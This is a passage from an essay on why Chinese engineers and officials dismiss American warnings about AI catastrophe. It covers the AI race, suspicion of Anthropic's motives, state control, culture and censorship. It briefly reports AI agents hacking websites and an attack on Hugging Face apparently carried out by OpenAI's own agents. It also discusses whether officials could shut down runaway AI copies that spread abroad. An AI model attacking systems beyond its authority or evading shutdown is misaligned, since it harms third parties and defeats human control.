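Some of them already have. The developer who told visitors about agents hacking websites belonged to a team that had written its own safety framework, and DeepSeek has published a paper on untrustworthy agents. Thorbecke expects more cases, because China has nearly 1,000 large language models and its companies are investing heavily in agents.

This explanation fits less well with the history of American worry about AI. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic soon after the release of GPT-3 in 2020, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. GPT-3 was far weaker than the models Chinese labs now offer, so if a model's abilities were enough to cause alarm, Chinese engineers would have been alarmed years ago.

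Engineers' worry may depend more on whether their lab is first than on how capable its models are. The first lab to build a model can't be sure how it will behave, while a lab six months behind can see that the leader's model hasn't caused a disaster. If this is right, Chinese engineers might stay calm as long as another lab was ahead of them, even by only a month or two.

Chinese engineers have information about the American models. Afra Wang writes in *Mandate of AI* that every researcher she met on her tour of the labs used Claude through some workaround. She also saw people online in China discussing Anthropic's 245-page report on Mythos Preview, but they were trying to work out how advanced the model was. Qian told Mint's reporters that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society, a second reason that would help explain this focus. Catching up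 with the American labs wouldn't necessarily change that culture.

If engineers are calm because Chinese labs trail American ones, American chip controls have the side effect of delaying the day when those labs take the danger seriously. In June Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, and Z.ai's Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long". But *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, a report from The Economist carried by Mint, predicts that the controls will be painful over the next year. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has already said training of its Hunyuan models will slow down.

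### Suspicion of American motives

Many Chinese commentators think American companies warn about AI to protect their own position. Chinese media call this "fear marketing", according to Hürriyet. *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (Lin, 2026) describes Chinese developers who dismiss the American panic as hypocrisy. People who think this way would probably respond differently to the same warning depending on who issues it and what they want China to do.

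The reactions in September fit that prediction. On 10 September, Guangming Online, a party-run news site, carried a Global Times report that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The passage translated in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) presents their fears without ridicule. Two days later, Dario Amodei published his call to slow down, in which he also asked Washington to keep its chip controls. On 14 September, China's foreign ministry called American appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival.

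One neutral article is weak evidence that the tone changed, but Sarah Sun, who founded the Open Community for AI Safety China in Shanghai, described a similar change to the *New York Times*. She said the American debate had inspired one in China, and that Amodei's criticism of China then caused a backlash. According to Hürriyet's summary, she said such messages make the warnings look like a pretext for holding China back and make it harder for people like her to raise awareness of AI safety.

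Amodei's essay is open to this reading because holding China back is part of his plan for slowing down. He argues that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, since Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. They should therefore keep that lead "as large as possible", he writes in a passage that Qian quotes. With a six-month lead, American labs could slow down by six months. If tighter controls set China back another three months, they could slow down by nine. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

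*紐時：中國對AI末日論存疑* (Central News Agency, 2026) reports that Amodei made a similar case in the *Financial Times*, where he wrote that democracies shouldn't sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Online commentators in China gave Anthropic an insulting nickname that likens it to a monster. Yuyuan Tantian, a blog affiliated with the state broadcaster, wrote that American tech leaders want only to slow down others who are catching up.

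*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, reports that Chinese experts saw little difference between Amodei and his American opponents. House Speaker Mike Johnson had rejected a moratorium because America would lose its edge over China. The experts concluded that both camps wanted to contain China.

*美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (Li Yuhua, 2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu, attributes American talk of an AI slowdown to each company's own motives. Li claims that Anthropic wants its strengths in safety to become the industry standard, OpenAI wants relief from its enormous spending, and Musk wants time for xAI to catch up. Li compares a joint slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's side planned to kill a guest. Li argues that if China agreed to slow down, American rules on testing models and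 monitoring compute could keep it behind, while refusing would expose it to accusations of neglecting safety.

Some Americans make the same accusations. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear for *regulatory capture*, getting the government to write rules that protect a company from competitors. *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* (UA.News, 2026) also cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, who thinks a slowdown would help the labs financially because each new model costs more than the last. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts Sacks's accusation. He says companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, while the fight over AI is public.

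Even if the accusations were true, they wouldn't show that AI is safe. A company can profit from fear of a real danger, as smoke alarm makers do.

Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of sincerity than essays, and Anthropic took one in November. On the 30th, Amodei announced that it had postponed pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. It had also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to alignment, security and monitoring. The sacrifice was modest, since smaller research projects continued and Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market. Its shares rose 16% that day. Within hours, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a flexible ceiling on how far AI may surpass human intelligence in response.

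At a forum in Hong Kong that week, leading Chinese academics still rejected the calls to slow down, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that scientific evidence and the market should set the pace, not powerful people with interests at stake. He recommended civil aviation's approach of safety standards and mandatory incident reporting.

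Others at the forum objected for reasons unrelated to American motives. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development comes before everything else. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said that recursive self-improvement (RSI) had already begun, but he too preferred other safeguards to a slowdown. Gao and Xue already accept much of the American view of the risks without supporting a pause, so trusting Anthropic more probably wouldn't change their minds.

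### How American companies used the race

American companies' lobbying has given China better reasons for suspicion. Transformer reports that as early as 2017, Altman sought billions in public money by warning American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

In 2024 a website with funding from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models before release. It warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments to the Trump administration on its planned AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz later launched a political fund that raised over $100 million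 and opposes, among other things, policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic. It still names Amodei as a key promoter of the race.

These campaigns show that companies used the Chinese threat to win money or avoid regulation, but not that they exaggerated the dangers of AI. In California, the lobbyists were fighting a safety law. A Chinese engineer who reads about the campaigns has good reason to distrust what American companies say about China, but less reason to distrust what they say about losing control of AI. This distinction is hard to maintain with OpenAI, which has used the race to argue against restrictions and has also called for a slowdown.

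Talk of a race has also hurt people in China who want stronger safeguards. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025 when Washington released the Action Plan, which opens by saying the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails.

### Trust in state control

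Afra Wang told the *New York Times* that Chinese officials can cut off an entire city's electricity at once, so it would be hard to convince them that an AI inside a computer is frightening. Lily Kuo writes in *The Straits Times* that Beijing could simply respond to a rogue AI by cutting the power, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible.

Past experience gives officials some reason for confidence. During the pandemic they locked down whole cities and tracked hundreds of millions of people. In *Shooting the Suns*, published in The Ideas Letter, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School writes that they also built China's internet and its censorship system together. He argues that because the Communist Party claims to lead everything, people see AI as an instrument and the party as ultimately responsible for its effects. An AI beyond anyone's control would therefore be a failure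 of the party as well as of the technology.

Xi Jinping's demand that AI stay "always under human control" fits this outlook, since it treats control as something governments can guarantee. An essay that the security minister, Chen Yixin, published on 13 September fits it too. Thorbecke reports in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that Chen worried most about deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" damaging social stability. Cyber threats to personal data came second, and he didn't mention human extinction. His top concerns involve people misusing AI, and a state with a large police force and many censors has experience in controlling people. But the list also partly reflects Chen's job, since his ministry is responsible for catching spies.

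China's internet regulators seem less confident. One of them, Wang Lihong, said in September that AI-assisted attacks were making traditional defences useless, and Framework 3.0 warns of loss of control. The evidence that engineers trust the state to contain AI is also weak. Some told Kevin Xu that making AI safe was the government's job, which could mean they trust officials or only that they don't want the responsibility.

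Cutting an AI system's power works only if officials notice the problem in time, control the right machines and can accept the consequences of turning them off. The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it is to notice in time. OpenAI didn't discover until a week after the attack that its own agents were probably responsible, and cutting their power then would have been too late.

Many of the relevant machines are also outside China. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that Chinese companies get nearly a quarter of their AI compute by remote access, according to a report from The Economist carried by Mint. Beijing can order a company to stop a job in Malaysia, but it can't cut off the data centre's power if the company has lost control of the job. It has even less authority over an American lab's AI on American servers. Officials could block traffic from abroad,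 but this wouldn't stop an agent that had already broken into computers in China.

Chinese open-weight models make the problem worse because Chinese officials can't switch off the copies that people run in other countries. China has spent three years giving away its most capable AI, as Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute writes in *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic*.

A case involving WeChat shows how disruptive a shutdown could be. More than a billion people use the app to talk, pay and run businesses. In September the American security company Calif simulated an attack, which AI tools could help create, that took over a WeChat account within seconds while the victim saw only an incoming call. WeChat's owner, Tencent, quickly fixed the flaw. If criminals had used it first, officials could have stopped the attack by turning off WeChat, but the shutdown itself would have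 badly disrupted daily life.

The size of today's best models does make them easier for a state to control. A runaway copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need a large server and couldn't run on someone's phone. China's government could probably shut down a single dangerous model in a Chinese data centre faster than most governments could. But its power over the country's electricity and citizens would help much less against many copies abroad, or against an agent that had spread before anyone noticed.

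### Culture and history

Other explanations start from the ideas about technology that people grow up with. Liang Fang of Concordia told the *New York Times* that people see AI as a companion because Chinese culture stresses the unity of people and nature, and AI comes from nature like everything else. The same article quotes a Chinese blogger who compared Western fears with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, about a scientist whose creation turns on him, and said Chinese culture has no such tradition.

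Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, told Thompson that the people building AI in the West were deeply shaped by the science fiction they read when they were young. His example is Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games*, which he describes as a story about a utopia after AGI. His theory therefore better explains why Americans want to build AGI than why they fear it.

The Chinese language may also make AI sound more ordinary. Bequelin points out that the word for "artificial" combines the characters for "person" and "work", so it suggests something made by people rather than something fake. The word for "general" in AGI, *tongyong*, suggests wide use. But engineers who read English-language papers for work also know the American meanings.

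China's history gives people stronger reasons to welcome technology. Bequelin traces the idea that technology can save the nation to Kang Youwei, a reformer who saw foreign powers carve up China in the late 19th century. Kang concluded that Europe was strong because of its material power, not its philosophy. Deng Xiaoping put science and technology at the centre of his reforms after 1978, and the economy grew about a hundredfold in four decades. Chinese students still learn that the country suffered because it missed the industrial revolution. According to a well-known political slogan, those who fall behind get beaten, and people who believe this see slowing down as the danger.

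Qian also writes in Asterisk that more than 24 million people had lost jobs in state enterprises by the end of 1999, while the government presented the reforms as inevitable. The anthropologist Xiang Biao says this left people with a "last bus" mentality, in which they expect to be left behind for good if they miss the latest opportunity. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. Someone who learns about AI for fear of being left behind may also be afraid of the technology, yet see no point in trying to stop it.

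Culture can't fully explain the doubt, because people who share a culture often disagree. Huang Tiejun, Zhang Bo and Pan Xudong have all warned about loss of control, though they share a language and history with the engineers who dismiss it. Researchers educated in Asia rated extinction or similar disempowerment at least as likely as those educated in North America did. Many Americans don't share the fear. The investor Marc Andreessen has written that the greatest risk of AI is Chinese global dominance, and Mark Zuckerberg worries more about concentrated power than about AI escaping control. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI labs slowed down, also rejects calls for them to do so.

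Some Chinese people also draw on Western stories when they think about robots and the future. Afra Wang, who grew up in China, says her idea of robots came from *Bicentennial Man*, a 1999 American film about a robot who becomes human. Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek used a Western video game, *Cyberpunk 2077*, to describe the future he fears. China also has old stories that can serve as warnings. Bequelin ends his essay with the archer Hou Yi, who saved the earth by shooting down nine of its ten suns, and suggests that people may need to do the same to suns they have made.

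Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment gave Thompson a narrower, more testable explanation. He said Americans have long interpreted AI news by asking whether it means AGI is close, so they fit every accident or breakthrough into that story. China's political leaders look at new evidence without that conclusion in mind. Sheehan adds that this doesn't make American safety researchers wrong. If he is right, a single incident should alarm Americans more than Chinese leaders, but a long series of incidents could still persuade both.

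### Incentives and limits on speech

Afra Wang argues that Chinese engineers stay silent because they leave the hardest questions to the government and the academics it supports, not because of their temperament. In her view, every society settles who may define the future before it settles who builds it. The heads of AI companies have claimed that right in Silicon Valley, while in China it belongs to the state. Her account fits the interviews better than an explanation based on national culture, because it would explain why senior scientists discuss catastrophe in public while engineers at companies rarely do.

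Engineers also have commercial reasons to keep going. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and must keep releasing new models to raise money, according to an Economist report carried by Mint. For such companies, "stalling out is an existential risk", says Ivan Su of the financial firm Morningstar, meaning that they could go bankrupt. Almost every team Wang met also admitted to fearing ByteDance's Doubao chatbot.

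American labs also face fierce competition and need huge sums of money, yet many of their employees speak out. One difference may be that these employees have more chances to make a career of safety. Anthropic has already moved some engineers to safety work and is reassigning over 100 more employees. People whose job is to look for dangers tend to find more of them, and they can say so without seeming disloyal. Engineers at Chinese labs probably have fewer safety jobs to move to, although ByteDance has set up a new safety department.

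The law and the police also limit public criticism of AI. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues that the Chinese debate is quiet because of state control rather than public consent. Her clearest example is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua who criticised facial recognition and a planned national system of online identification. Authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account. Censors have also removed articles warning that China was becoming an "AI island" or that AI would lower the quality of creative work.

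Company leaders also have reason to be wary of the government. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, largely disappeared from public view for five years after he criticised financial regulators. In 2026 the government barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it investigated Meta's purchase of the firm, and then blocked the deal.

None of these people got into trouble for saying that AI might destroy humanity. State media reported the Anthropic researchers' fears, and scientists such as Huang Tiejun have discussed the subject for years. Yaqiu Wang notes that people can complain about scams and job losses. The government is far less tolerant of organised pressure, and it has crushed most of the independent groups that could turn private worries into a campaign. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open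 letter asking the US government for rules to slow AI, according to a *New York Times* article that Cowhig quotes. It would be much riskier for employees of DeepSeek or Alibaba to send a similar letter to Beijing.

An engineer's silence is weak evidence that he isn't worried. Suppose he has a 50% chance of being worried, and only worried engineers speak out. If 30% of worried engineers speak out, his silence lowers that chance to 41% (0.35 ÷ 0.85). If only 2% do, his silence lowers it to 49.5%.

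The same calculation gives no reason to assume that silent engineers are secretly afraid of AI. Moonshot's technicians called safety research "overrated" when foreign visitors asked about it. They could have given a polite, empty answer, so they probably meant what they said. Statements from engineers who have left Chinese labs for jobs abroad would be better evidence. If fear of punishment explains much of the silence, those engineers should sound clearly more worried about AI than their former colleagues.

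### The predicted Chinese alarm

On 23 November the *New York Times* published an opinion article headlined "China's A.I. Freak out Is Coming. Just Wait." The party newspaper *Global Times* attacked it a few days later. According to *Global Times*'s hostile summary, the article says many Americans are reluctant to slow AI down because they fear Chinese rivals will race ahead. The summary also says the article predicts that China will panic too and clamp down on its own companies, so Americans worried about losing their lead should be patient.

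The Global Times compared the article to a work of fiction. It wrote that a "freak-out" is "simply not how China's governance works", and that China has none "now or on the horizon" because its AI industry grows under careful policy and strong safety measures.

Beijing's past conduct makes that hard to accept. In 2020 the authorities abruptly halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and their treatment of Manus was almost as harsh. According to Hsu, Chinese officials have also reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to some models. These cases show that the government can restrain a company quickly when it feels threatened, but not that it will come to see AI itself as the threat. *Qiushi*'s warning in November about an "intelligence explosion" makes that more plausible than it was in September.

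Officials could also clamp down on AI even if engineers still doubted the warnings. They could halt a training run because they feared for social stability, even if the people running it thought it was safe.

Americans may be able to slow AI development without waiting for China to panic about the risks. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones, about twice the present lag, if they couldn't follow them closely. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have fewer new models and methods to learn from, so they would probably slow down too.

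The Global Times drew the opposite lesson from the dispute. It expects hawks in Washington to use the alarm over AI to demand tighter chip controls, and it urged China to work even harder on its own chips and AI.
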